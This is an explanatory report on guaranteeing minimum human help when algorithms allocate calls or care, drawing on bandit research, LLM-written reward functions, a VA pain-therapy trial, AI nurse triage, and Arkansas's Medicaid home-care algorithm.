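A third study looked at health behaviour, not just listening. Verma and colleagues describe a trial with 34,453 women in which staff called about 35% of the treatment group, chosen by the decision-focused index. Interviewers later asked women about their use of iron, folic acid and calcium supplements after birth. The trial, also reported in *Beyond Listenership* (2025), found improvements in health behaviour among women who got calls, compared with women in the control group whom the index would also have picked. This comparison is a sound way to measure what calls do for selected women, but the cost of a guarantee also depends on what calls would do for everyone else.

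### Why the real cost can be lower than a simulated one

The ranking in Herlihy and colleagues' simulation is based on exact knowledge of how each client responds to calls. A real ranking is based on estimates, and many of the people at the top will have overestimated gains. If errors account for half the variance in predicted gains, the real differences between clients are, on average, half as large as the predicted ones. Moving a call from someone with a predicted gain of 0.5 engaged weeks to someone with a predicted gain of 0.2 would then lose about 0.15 engaged weeks instead of 0.3. A programme that uses its own uncorrected predictions to calculate how many engaged weeks are lost to a floor will therefore tend to overstate the loss.

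Errors of this size are plausible. Before their trial, Mate and colleagues compared ways of sorting 4,238 women into clusters and measured how well each cluster described its members' behaviour without calls. The typical error in a probability was about 0.03 when they grouped women by that behaviour, and about 0.23 when they grouped them by registration details such as age and education. But only registration details were available for a newly enrolled woman, so the software had to predict her cluster from them. The effects of calls were harder to estimate, because the records contained far less behaviour with calls than without.

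A floor can also make up for some of the engagement it loses by producing data about people the ranking neglects. Suppose 20 of the 80 clients classed as Binas live in one district and respond to calls exactly as Asha does. Without a floor, the staff never call them, and the programme's calls add 12.7 engaged weeks every week. With a floor of 0.05, the district gets at least one call a week, and after about six months the staff would have good evidence that their estimate for it was too low. The programme could then treat all 40 responsive clients alike while keeping the floor for everyone. Its calls would add 14.2 engaged weeks every week, compared with 12.7 without the floor.

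The gain depends on the estimates being badly wrong. If they were right, the floor of 0.05 would just mean 1.2 fewer engaged weeks every week. A programme could also get the data from a temporary experiment, which would lose fewer engaged weeks than a permanent floor but leave clients with no guarantee afterwards.

Simulations can also understate the loss from a guarantee. In the first Indian trial, round robin's loss was larger than in the simulation, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell which is closer to the truth.

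### Protecting people while the software learns

A new service that doesn't know which kind of help works might try several treatments, one person at a time. Ordinary learning methods are designed for a high average benefit across all participants, so they allow poor results for early participants if later ones do well.

Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, measure success with an average that gives more weight to the people with the lowest expected benefit. A setting, q, controls how much more. Suppose half the participants have an expected benefit of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.5, while the weighted average is 0.18 with q = 1 and 0.13 with q = 3. As q grows, the weighted average approaches the expected benefit of the worst-off participant.

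The cost of learning is the gap between this average and the benefit of the best treatment. With n treatments, T participants and results that vary by about σ, the smallest gap that any method can guarantee, ignoring constants and logarithms, is:

σ × √(n^max(1, q) / T)

For q up to 1, this bound is the same as the one for ordinary learning, so moderate protection for early participants adds little to the gap. Stricter protection adds much more. With ten treatments and q = 3, the gap is ten times as large as under ordinary learning, and the service needs 100 times as many participants to reduce it to the same level.

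The proof uses a case in which one treatment works and the others do nothing. At first, each participant has only a one-in-n chance of getting the right one, and such low chances pull a strict average down sharply. The service can't raise those chances quickly, because it learns only when it happens to use the treatment that works.

Sarkar and colleagues also give a method that matches the bound. Earlier methods began by trying all the treatments equally often. The new one puts them in random order and tries those near the top more often, until it finds one that is very likely to do some good. It then pairs riskier trials with uses of that treatment, so that no participant's expected benefit falls too low while the search continues. For q of at least 1, the new method shrinks the guaranteed gap by a factor of about √n compared with the best earlier method.

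In this model every participant gets some treatment, so the bound measures how much is lost by protecting people from badly chosen treatments, not from getting no treatment. It would apply to a phone programme testing ten scripts for its calls, but not to deciding who gets a call.

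## Keeping a guarantee when priorities are rewritten

So far, an engaged week has counted the same for everyone. Programmes often want to change that. A funder may ask for more help for poor families, or staff may report that older mothers are missing appointments. Programmes usually respond by reweighting, which means the software multiplies the value of an engaged week by a larger number for the favoured group, then recalculates the indexes.

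Suppose 30 of the 80 clients like Bina have low incomes, and an official writes "prioritise low-income clients". If each of their engaged weeks now counts w times as much, their Whittle index rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × w, and nobody else's changes. Without a floor, the 20 weekly calls then move as follows.

| Weight on low-income clients | Their index | Weekly calls to them | Weekly calls to the 20 Ashas | Engaged weeks added by all calls |
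|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 20 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 20 | 0 | 4.0 |

A weight of 2 has no effect, because 0.4 is still below an engaged Asha's 0.5. A weight of 3 puts the low-income clients ahead of engaged Ashas but behind lapsed ones. At 5 they outrank everyone, and the Ashas go from a call every week to none. An official who saw no effect at 2 could easily try 5 next, without knowing that 20 people not mentioned in the instruction would lose all their calls. The other 50 Binas get no calls at any of these weights.

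### From a sentence to a reward function

The table shows why it is hard to set weights by hand. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, gave the job to a language model. Their system turns an instruction into a reward function, a short piece of code that states how much each client's present state is worth. It works in a loop:

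1. A person writes the instruction. The software adds a list of the facts it holds about each client, such as age, education and income, and explains how to refer to them in code.
2. The language model writes several candidate reward functions.
3. For each candidate, the software trains an allocation policy and simulates the programme under it.
4. The software works out what share of all the engaged weeks came from each age group, education level and income bracket.
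5. The language model reads these shares and picks the candidate that best fits the instruction. The winner goes into the next request as an example, and the loop starts again.

A person only has to supply the first sentence. Behari and colleagues report that, in a simulation based on ARMMAN's records, the results were close to those of reward functions designed by people.

One weakness is that the model scores candidate reward functions by shares. With a weight of 5 in the example above, low-income clients' engaged weeks rise from 6 to 10 a week, but their share of the total rises from 18% to 42%, mostly because the Ashas lose so much. A reward function can therefore look successful partly because it makes other people worse off.

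The code can also leave people out altogether. Behari and colleagues give an example of the kind of function their method produces. It assigns a reward of 10 for an engaged client aged 20 to 25 with a high-school education, 1 for an unengaged client in the same age group, and 0 for anyone outside it. A call to a 30-year-old then earns no reward, however much it helps her. Her index is zero, so she can get a call only if there are more calls than people with a positive index.

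Combining two priorities adds another ambiguity. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, show that a request to favour two groups can become a product or a sum. If s is 1 for an engaged client and 0 otherwise, and "poor" and "old" are each 1 or 0, the two versions are:

reward = s × poor × old

reward = s × poor + s × old

The first formula counts only clients who are both poor and old. The second counts clients in only one group once and clients in both groups twice. Both formulas give nothing to clients in neither group, although the official asked only that these groups get priority. Adding "s" to the second formula would fix this, since every engaged week would then count at least once.

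### Choosing between candidates

In the Decision-Language Model, the language model writes the candidate functions and picks one. Verma and colleagues found that its choices were erratic when an instruction named two groups. It sometimes favoured one group heavily, and sometimes picked a function when another candidate was better for both. In tests on invented data, whichever named group did worse lost an average of 7.8% of its engagement, although the instruction had asked for both to gain.

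Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, takes the final choice away from the language model. The model still writes the candidates, 20 in the experiments. A separate component then scores each candidate on each part of the instruction, usually by simulation, and a fixed formula picks the winner. The user chooses among three formulas, known as social welfare functions. Suppose three candidates have these scores:

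| Candidate | Score for low-income clients | Score for older clients | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The utilitarian function picks the candidate with the highest sum of scores (A), the Nash function the one with the highest product (B), and the egalitarian function the one whose lower score is highest (C). An official can see the scores and explain the choice, which is hard when a language model outputs only a winner. Errors in the scores also have a limited effect. If each score is between 0.9 times the true value and the true value divided by 0.9, the chosen candidate falls short of the best one by at most 19% (1 − 0.9²).

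The main test covered 2,100 women over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week. Verma and colleagues used ARMMAN's records for how the women behaved without calls, but invented the effects of live calls because there were too few records to estimate them well. They tried 18 instructions, each favouring one or two groups defined by age, income or education.

They also tested whether the systems could avoid side effects. For instance, an instruction to favour low-income women can take engagement away from well-educated women. They measured these effects by comparing how engagement was distributed across groups, such as education levels, before and after the change. They used earth mover's distance, which grows with the amount of engagement that moves and how far it moves along the scale.

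| Method | Gain to prioritised groups, in % (summed if there are two) | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model, priorities only | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Decision-Language Model, also asked to avoid side effects | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model, priorities only | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| Social Choice Language Model, side effects included in the scoring | 15.4 | 0.099 |

Asking the language model to avoid side effects hardly reduced them, and it eliminated the gain to the groups the instruction favoured. Scoring the side effects separately cut them by more than two-thirds. The gain did not shrink, and its rise from 13.1 to 15.4 could be due to chance. The tests used an early Gemini model, and a current one might handle the longer request better. But the user would still be relying on the model to balance the two aims, with no formula to check the balance against.

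Like other group guarantees, this protection does not ensure that any particular individual gets help. Side effects are measured against the ranking used before the instruction, so a perfect score preserves any starvation that ranking caused.

In this test, the staff could have guaranteed every woman a minimum of one call, though only just. They could make 2,520 calls over 12 weeks, and promising one to each of the 2,100 women would have committed 83% of those calls.

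### Learning from noisy judgements

The loop is slow for a large programme because every candidate needs its own simulation. It also relies on a strong language model, which usually means sending information to an outside company. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model, Phi-3 Mini, to write a good reward function on the first attempt.

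Their training data came from 190 instructions. For each one, a larger language model produced 20 candidates and compared 50 pairs of them by their simulated results, judging each pair ten times. This gave 9,500 pairs, each with an estimate, q, of how often the judge preferred the first candidate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard training method, makes a model more likely to produce the candidates the judge prefers.

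The difficulty is that the judgements are unreliable. An instruction to favour "older individuals" doesn't say how old, and a judge has to work out who would get calls under each function. Kim and colleagues argue that more data won't solve this, since people disagree with one another and change their minds. Their version of the method, DPO-PRO, therefore moves each estimate against whatever the model in training currently believes, by up to:

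√(ρ × q × (1 − q))

Suppose ρ = 0.1 and the judge preferred the first candidate in a pair six times out of ten. The adjustment is then 0.15. If the model already ranks the first candidate higher, training uses 0.45 for q instead of 0.6, which discourages confident predictions on close calls. If the judge had preferred that candidate nine times out of ten, q would fall only to 0.81.

Kim and colleagues simulated a programme with 2,100 women and 210 weekly calls, and scored the resulting policies with human-written reward functions. The best version of DPO-PRO achieved 95% of the Decision-Language Model's score, compared with 90% for ordinary DPO. When the researchers deliberately reversed some of the training preferences, both trained models improved, to 97% and 94%. They suggest that the original judgements were already so noisy that extra noise stopped the models from fitting accidental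 patterns. The loop takes longer with each client added, while the trained model takes the same time for any number of clients.

Two published examples show how much depends on interpretation. When asked to favour young and elderly women, the model trained with ordinary DPO wrote a function that gave 3 extra points for age, 2 for low education and 1 for low income. The more cautious DPO-PRO model gave no points for income but still gave 2 for education. (The printed formulas add these points whether or not a woman is engaged. That would leave every index unchanged, so presumably she earns the points only when she is engaged.) On that reading, the DPO-PRO function counts a middle-aged woman with little schooling three times as much as a middle-aged graduate, although the instruction mentioned only age. When asked to favour women who had chosen midday calls and registered through a non-profit,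 the ordinary model gave more weight to the 10.30–12.30 slot than to 12.30–3.00, while the DPO-PRO model counted only the later slot.

A programme might hope that a language model would notice an unfair result without being asked. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested models' own sense of fairness by giving them questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. Each question describes ten items divided among four people and asks one of the four about her own share. The models nearly always accepted a division in which nobody would prefer another person's share, but they accepted weaker standards of fairness much less often than people did.

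The wording of the question also changed the standard of fairness. People judged 73% of shares fair when asked whether their share was acceptable, but only 31% when asked whether they would rather swap. Among the models, Phi-4 fell from 63% to 26%, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from 25% to 46%. Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models. When a model could see only its own share, it usually checked whether it had at least a quarter of the total value. When asked about swapping, it mostly considered its own gain, unless the division left it nothing to envy. Training on people's answers did not fix the differences. One model learned to repeat the most common answer, and another became much less accurate on questions about swapping.

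The study asked models to judge a share from the recipient's position rather than to divide help as a planner would, and it left out need and merit. It is therefore weak evidence about how a model would write a reward function. But it gives people running a programme no reason to expect that a model will add a consistent minimum if nobody specifies one.

### Soft fairness under pressure

Another approach is to build fairness into the objective, most simply with a bonus. Suppose the programme adds 0.4 to the score of anyone who has had no call for ten weeks. Bina's score then rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which puts her ahead of the engaged Ashas, and she gets a call about every ten weeks. Now suppose an official doubles the weight on the Ashas, perhaps because most of them are first-time mothers. Their indexes rise to 1.0 when engaged and 1.6 when lapsed. With the bonus unchanged, Bina's 0.6 is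 no longer enough, and she gets no calls.

A hard constraint doesn't fail in this way, because other priorities can't outweigh it. If Bina must get a call by week 10, the software makes that call before it applies the ranking. Multiplying the Ashas' weight by two or by a thousand affects only the calls that remain.

More sophisticated forms of soft fairness resist reweighting to different degrees. The risk-aware index hardly evened out the calls in simulation, but its steep penalty does prioritize people in the worst states. Doubling a group's penalty raises it as much as lowering each member's estimated chance of engagement by about 0.035, so a modest change in weights won't outweigh a large difference in need. But such a change does decide the order among people in similar states, and a large enough weight overcomes any fixed penalty.

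Li and Varakantham propose a lottery called SoftFair, in which the chance of being drawn first rises with the benefit of a call:

chance ∝ e^(c × benefit)

The programme sets the value of c. When c is zero, everyone has the same chance, and as c grows the lottery turns into a ranking. In a simulation of 100 sleep apnoea patients with ten interventions a round, SoftFair kept 93% of the benefit, compared with 79% for choosing at random and 98% for a policy that always chose the largest immediate gains. SoftFair spread the interventions about as widely as if 72 patients had shared them equally, while the equivalent number for the largest-gains policy was 14.

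SoftFair gives everyone some chance of a call, but reweighting can make that chance tiny. If one of two clients like Bina has a low income, then with c = 2 and a weight of 5 on low-income clients, she is about five times as likely as the other to be drawn first. At a weight of 10 she is 37 times as likely, and at 20 about 2,000 times. The other client could spend her whole time in the programme without a call.

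*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) aims for equal outcomes between groups instead. In its example, which is also an argument against floors, a diabetes programme has a few glucose monitors to send out, and one group of patients will control their blood sugar with or without a monitor. Giving that group a share takes monitors from people who need them. The first of the paper's two methods repeatedly gives the next unit of budget to the group with the lowest average outcome. The second maximises the product of the groups' outcomes, with a correction because the plain product favours small groups. In a simulation of a maternal health programme, these methods lost at most 15% in efficiency and made outcomes two to four times as equal.

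Increasing the reward for helping a group can fail to favour that group under these methods. If the software doubles the reward for low-income clients, they appear twice as well off, so the first method sends the next calls to other groups. The product method makes the same choices as before, because doubling one factor doubles the product for every allocation. An official who wants to favour a group under either method has to change the objective in some other way. Inside each group, both methods still rank people by Whittle index, so they can leave individuals without help.

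Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, apply such formulas to individuals. Each person has a chance of help, p, an expected benefit from it, μ, and a weight, w. The weighted Nash version maximises the product of everyone's expected benefits, each raised to the power of that person's weight:

(μ1 × p1)^w1 × (μ2 × p2)^w2 × …

Raising anyone's chance by 1% raises her expected benefit by 1%, whatever the size of that benefit. The best chances therefore depend only on the weights, and each person's chance is proportional to her weight, provided that no chance exceeds 1. With equal weights, all 100 clients have a 0.2 chance, which protects Bina well. The next table shows what happens when the official raises the weight on the 30 low-income clients, first without a floor and then with a floor of 0.1.

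| Weight on the 30 | Chance for each of the 30, no floor | Chance for each of the other 70, no floor | Chance for each of the 30, with floor | Chance for each of the other 70, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

At a weight of 2, the floor has no effect because the formula already gives everyone more than 0.1. At weights of 5 and above, only the floor keeps the other 70 from losing more.

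Weights matter less in versions of the formula that penalize inequality more. In one, quadrupling a client's weight only doubles her chance. The extreme version maximizes the lowest expected benefit regardless of weights, but it gives the most help to the clients who benefit least from that help. If a call adds 0.5 engaged weeks for each Asha and 0.2 for each Bina, each Bina gets a 0.23 chance of a call and each Asha gets 0.09, which is below the floor.

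Pardeshi and colleagues also give a method that learns how much each person benefits from help as it runs, and prove that it loses little welfare while learning, whichever version the programme chooses. Their model assumes that a person's benefit from help stays the same over time and that she gains nothing without it, so it leaves out lapses and recoveries. These formulas can be a good default for dividing the calls left after the floors are met.

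### What a floor leaves open to instructions

The 0.43 in the table doesn't depend on the Nash formula. If all 100 clients have a floor of 0.1 calls a week and an instruction favours 30 of them, the other 70 keep 7 calls a week between them. The 30 can receive at most the remaining 13, or 0.43 each. In general, with m favoured clients and a floor ℓ:

most calls per favoured client = [k − ℓ × (N − m)] / m

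The answer can't exceed 1, because nobody gets more than one call a week. The formula contains no weights, so it gives the same limit whether the official asked for a slight preference or an overwhelming one, and whether or not the language model interpreted the request correctly.

| Floor | Calls kept for the other 70 | Most calls for the 30 | Most for each of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 0.67 |
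| 0.05 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 13 | 0.43 |
| 0.15 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 6 | 0.20 |

Even with floors in place, an instruction can greatly reduce the number of calls a person gets. Without special priorities, each Asha gets 0.6 calls a week, but a weight of 5 on low-income clients cuts this to 0.1. The programme promised her only that much, so if it wants to protect people from sudden losses as well as starvation, it needs a second promise, such as a limit on how fast anyone's calls can fall.

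The limit also depends on where the software applies the floor. Deadlines and guaranteed chances take effect outside the ranking, so weights don't affect them. A debt counter adds what the programme owes a client to her index, so when other people's weights rise, she waits longer for her debt to grow enough to outrank them. With V = 10, a weight of 5 on low-income clients would delay the first call to Bina, who doesn't get the weight, until about week 80, and a weight of 20 would delay it until about week 380. Zamir and Hou's index has a similar weakness because it caps the extra score a floor can add. With their cap of 5, Bina scores 5.2 after the boost, and a weight above 26 would put the low-income clients ahead of her. A programme that uses either method should rescale the indexes whenever the weights change, or keep a deadline as a backstop.

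A sudden change in weights can also bunch deadlines together. Suppose the maximum gap is ten weeks and staff call 12 Ashas in the last week before the change. If none of them ranks high enough for another call, all 12 come due ten weeks later, along with the five other unfavoured Binas due that week, which takes up 17 of the 20 calls. If the group were slightly larger, some people would get their calls late unless staff counted upcoming deadlines and started calling early.

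### When the priority is legitimate

A floor limits good instructions as much as bad ones. Suppose a nurse has sound reasons to want the 30 low-income clients called every two weeks. That takes 15 calls a week, and the floor leaves only 13. The programme could find two more calls a week, narrow the priority to 25 people, or lower the floor for the other 70 to one call every 14 weeks. Any of these may be reasonable, but the last breaks a promise to 70 people, so the programme should make that choice openly rather than let it result from a number in a reward function.

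The conflict disappears when the favoured group is small. With a floor of 0.1, the programme can call 11 people every week and still meet the floor for the other 89. Prioritising a few clients in serious trouble therefore rarely requires an exception, but prioritising a third of the register usually conflicts with the floor.

If the priority is meant to last, the programme can turn it into a guarantee. A floor of 0.3 for the 30 clients and 0.1 for everyone else takes 9 + 7 = 16 calls a week, or 80% of the budget. This protects the favoured clients more firmly than a high weight, which the next instruction could remove. But it would leave only four calls a week for the ranking, and several permanent priorities like this would soon use up the budget.

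Reweighting also changes what the floor appears to cost. Before the instruction, the floor lost 19% of the benefit of the calls. With a weight of 5, the new objective counts each low-income client's engaged week five times, and by that measure the loss is 22%. For weights above 4, the figure in this example is:

price of the floor = 35% − 65% / weight

The share of weighted benefit lost to the floor approaches 35% because the floor reserves 7 of the 20 calls for people whose benefit now carries very little weight. But the floor now increases the number of unweighted engaged weeks. With a weight of 5, the calls add 5.2 engaged weeks every week with the floor and 4.0 without it, because two of the reserved calls go to Ashas, who gain the most if staff call when they have lapsed. An official who saw only the weighted figure would conclude that the floor reduces the benefit by more than before,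 so a programme should report both figures whenever it changes the weights.

### Who may change the floor

These limits offer clients little protection if the person who sets the weights can also lower the guaranteed minimum. In the Social Choice Language Model, the same user writes the instruction, picks the welfare function and can weight some parts of the instruction more than others. Protection against side effects is also part of the instruction, so the user can leave it out. That is reasonable for a tool that helps someone express a preference, but a guarantee to clients needs to hold even when the user's preferences change.

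The simplest arrangement is for the language model to write only the reward function and for separate software to apply the floors before it uses the resulting ranking, so that the model cannot change them. Lowering a floor then requires a decision by someone other than the person who sets priorities, such as a board or a clinical lead. The decision must state a start date, and the affected clients must be notified. Raising a floor also requires a check, because a higher floor could take the committed share above 100%.

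Separating the two powers also limits the harm from people who learn to write effective instructions. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists misaligned or strategic human feedback among the problems that research on such reward functions still has to address. A district manager might describe a priority in terms that fit her own district's clients. With a floor of 0.1, she could gain for them at most what remains after the floors are met.

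A programme needs a way to suspend the floor in emergencies. During an outbreak, it may want to give all 20 calls to the people at risk. It can allow this for a fixed number of weeks, after which the floor returns automatically. A two-week suspension delays promised calls much as a two-week office closure would. If the suspension has no end date, the 70 clients outside the priority group no longer have a guarantee.

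A floor covers only the people on the register, so someone who can remove a client can end her guarantee without changing the floor itself. SAHELI's rule of excluding women after six weeks of silence did this automatically, and an instruction to "focus on active clients" could do it to many people at once. The authority that protects the floor should therefore also approve the rules for removing people from the register.

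## Choosing guarantees where AI decides who gets human help

A guarantee of at least one call every ten weeks suits a programme whose clients stay for a year or more and can safely wait. It would be little use to a cancer patient with a fever, or to someone who needs help getting out of bed every morning. Software now affects how much human help people like these receive, and services differ widely in what they promise those it rates as needing little.

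### A therapist's message as the minimum

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people with chronic pain ways to cope, often in ten weekly sessions. According to *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, the protocol for a trial funded by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, only half of the department's patients had access to a trained CBT therapist. Some patients improve after a few sessions and others need much more contact, so giving everyone the same course wastes some of the therapists' time.

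The researchers, led by John Piette, let software decide how much of that time each patient got. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its earlier choices. Their 2022 paper covers 278 patients with chronic back pain, all of whom had a ten-week course by phone. In the comparison group, a therapist offered each patient a 45-minute call every week. Patients in the other group answered a short automated call every day about their pain, mood, sleep and step counts. As Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022) describes, the software used the answers to choose one of these options for each patient each week:

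- a 45-minute call with a therapist, to work on problems with practising the skills and walking more
- a 15-minute call with a therapist
- a recorded session, including a voice message in which a therapist responded to the patient's own reports

The main test used a disability score from 0 to 24, where lower is better. After three months, the group whose sessions the software chose scored 0.72 points lower on average than the group given weekly long calls, with a 95% range from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher. This met the trial's aim of showing that the software's choices were not meaningfully worse, but it did not show that they were better. By six months the difference was 1.24 points. Neuroscience News reports these further results.

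| Result | Software chose the sessions | Weekly 45-minute calls |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful improvement in disability at six months | 37% | 19% |
| Meaningful improvement in pain intensity at six months | 29% | 17% |
| Completed all ten weeks | 82% | 57% |

Healio quotes the researchers as saying that therapist time was 30% of what weekly 45-minute sessions require. The paper's abstract says only that it was less than half. Missed sessions may explain the difference, since many patients in the comparison group did not attend all ten.

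At 30%, each patient takes an average of 13.5 minutes of a therapist's time a week. A clinic with 22.5 therapist hours a week could then treat 100 patients, compared with 30 if each had a long call every week. The clinic avoids starvation by adding a kind of help that takes less therapist time and promising it to everyone, whereas the approaches described so far share out a fixed number of calls.

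The recorded message was the floor in this trial, the least a patient could get in any week. It was fairly generous, because a therapist had looked at the patient's reports and responded to them, and the daily calls gave the software a regular chance to detect that someone was getting worse. But a service that guaranteed only one message a week could send some patients ten messages and never let them speak to a therapist.

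The trial also can't show what the messages achieve alone, because the software decided who got them and when. *Telehealth and Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy-Based Treatments for High-Impact Chronic Pain*, a larger trial, offers indirect evidence. It compared coach-led therapy, a self-completed online course and usual care among 2,331 patients. I.M. Matters' *Online CBT improved high-impact chronic pain* (2025) reports that both kinds of therapy improved pain more than usual care did. Therapy without a therapist can therefore help, although an online course differs from a weekly message.

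Anyone adopting this design also has to decide what happens when a patient stops answering the daily calls. The software had the data it needed for 94% of its decisions. For the other 6%, a live call would be the safest default, since silence may mean the patient is too unwell or discouraged to answer.

### Calls that no longer go straight to a clinician

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is adding an AI voice agent to its nurse line at all eight of its locations. The agent, built by Ellipsis Health, collects details from callers and filters out non-clinical requests. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell by almost two-thirds during a pilot. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, puts the share at 75% before and 26% after, with a projected saving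 of 7,200 staff hours a year.

These figures don't show how many patients eventually spoke to a nurse, because the agent can pass callers on after taking their details. They don't measure mistakes either. Yesil gives the example of a low-grade fever, which can signal a life-threatening infection in someone having chemotherapy. At the pilot's rates, 490 fewer calls in every 1,000 go straight to a nurse. If 2% of those callers had an urgent symptom and the agent recognised 95% of these cases, it would miss about one urgent case for every 2,000 calls to the line, and the misses would not show up in the staff hours saved.

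Yesil recommends tracking how accurately the agent escalates calls, but describes no rule for a patient who simply asks for a nurse. Tracking protects future patients once enough errors have appeared in the records, but a patient who thinks the agent has misunderstood her needs a way to bypass it during that call.

Mental health workers at the health provider Kaiser Permanente say patients are already struggling to get through. In *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients*, Romeo (2026) interviewed Harimandir Khalsa, who assesses psychiatric patients by phone at a Kaiser centre in northern California. Her team has shrunk from nine people to three in just over three years, and automated tools have taken over some of the work. Khalsa takes almost two dozen calls a day, up to a third of them from patients who have had trouble getting appropriate care. Some tell her they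 have been "sent all over the place". Several Kaiser workers also blame the staff cuts and new tools for dangerous delays, missed diagnoses and poor treatment decisions.

These accounts come from one side of a labour dispute, and workers are seeking limits on such tools through collective bargaining and legislation. The staff cuts and the automation happened together, so we can't tell from the workers' experience how much each contributed. But Khalsa's calls may understate the problem, since she speaks only to patients who kept trying.

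The staffing figures limit what Kaiser could promise at that centre. If the other two clinicians take as many calls as Khalsa, the team can speak to about 70 people a day. However good the software was, Kaiser could honour a right to speak to one of them the same day only if no more than about 70 people a day used it.

### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, to pay for carers for people who need daily help with tasks such as washing, cooking and getting out of bed. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgement to set the weekly hours of care. After that, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm then sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

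The programme served about 8,800 people. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, younger disabled people could previously get up to 56 hours a week. The algorithm limited most people to fewer than 40, with more for those who met special criteria, such as needing a breathing machine. Seven people sued in January 2017. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) records their claim that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, which would reduce 56 hours to about 32.

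In February 2017, a judge temporarily stopped the state from reassessing the seven and cutting their hours, and the Supreme Court upheld that order. In May 2018, the judge barred the state from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it properly adopted the underlying rule. The judge did so because the state's public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

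The second ruling therefore guaranteed proper notice but no hours of care. It also did not require a person to make the decision or the algorithm to be accurate. The state responded with an emergency rule that let it keep using the algorithm. The judge held the state in contempt, but as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, the Supreme Court ruled 5–2 that the emergency rule complied with his order.

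Going back to the nurses' judgement was not a simple alternative. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an official of the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, who wrote that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The agency had some reason to object, because two nurses may give different hours to people with the same needs. But a fixed formula can't respond to a need that its questions don't cover. One compromise is to let nurses depart from the formula under published criteria and require them to record why.

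Arkansas later replaced the algorithm with a simpler system. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by campaigners who had fought the algorithm, 30% of the people in the programme were ineligible for any care under the new system. Many lost their care immediately, before they could appeal. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) describes three people who appealed at once and asked to keep their care in the meantime. The state cut it anyway, and they went without for several months. Each received $120,000 in the settlement.

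The state would have protected all these people better by instead guaranteeing that nobody's hours would change until an appeal was over, and that no single reassessment could cut them by more than a set amount. With a limit of 10% a year, a 43% cut would take more than five years, which leaves time to discover that the formula is wrong. But if the budget is fixed, such limits also prevent the state from moving hours from people who no longer need them to new applicants who do.

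### Legal rights to a person

In the European Union, the main right to human involvement comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. When the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

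Several limits make this weaker than a general right to speak to someone:

- It covers only decisions made solely by software. If a nurse genuinely reviews each case and can change the result, Article 22 does not apply.
- The effect must be significant. Losing home care would surely qualify, but missing one encouraging phone call might not.
- Where a law authorises the automated decision, that law has to contain suitable safeguards, and these need not include human intervention. A public benefits algorithm could fall into this category.
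- It sets no minimum amount of help. A person can review the decision and still award nothing.

The first limit is narrower than it looks, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. A ranked list that staff follow without question might therefore count, even though a person makes each decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data. The regulation also gives organisations a month to respond to a request, and up to two more in complex cases, so the regulation is little use to someone who needs help today. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a programme that relies on that article should check the current text.

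Spain's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) goes further for customer service. It prohibits companies from making automated systems their only means of contact. Customers must be able to ask for a person at any point in a conversation with a chatbot or answering system, and companies must connect 95% of those requests in under three minutes. Companies must also answer 95% of all calls in that time, and a call counts as answered only if the caller can explain the problem and ask for a person. They may not end a call because the wait has become too long, and they must give priority to older and disabled callers.

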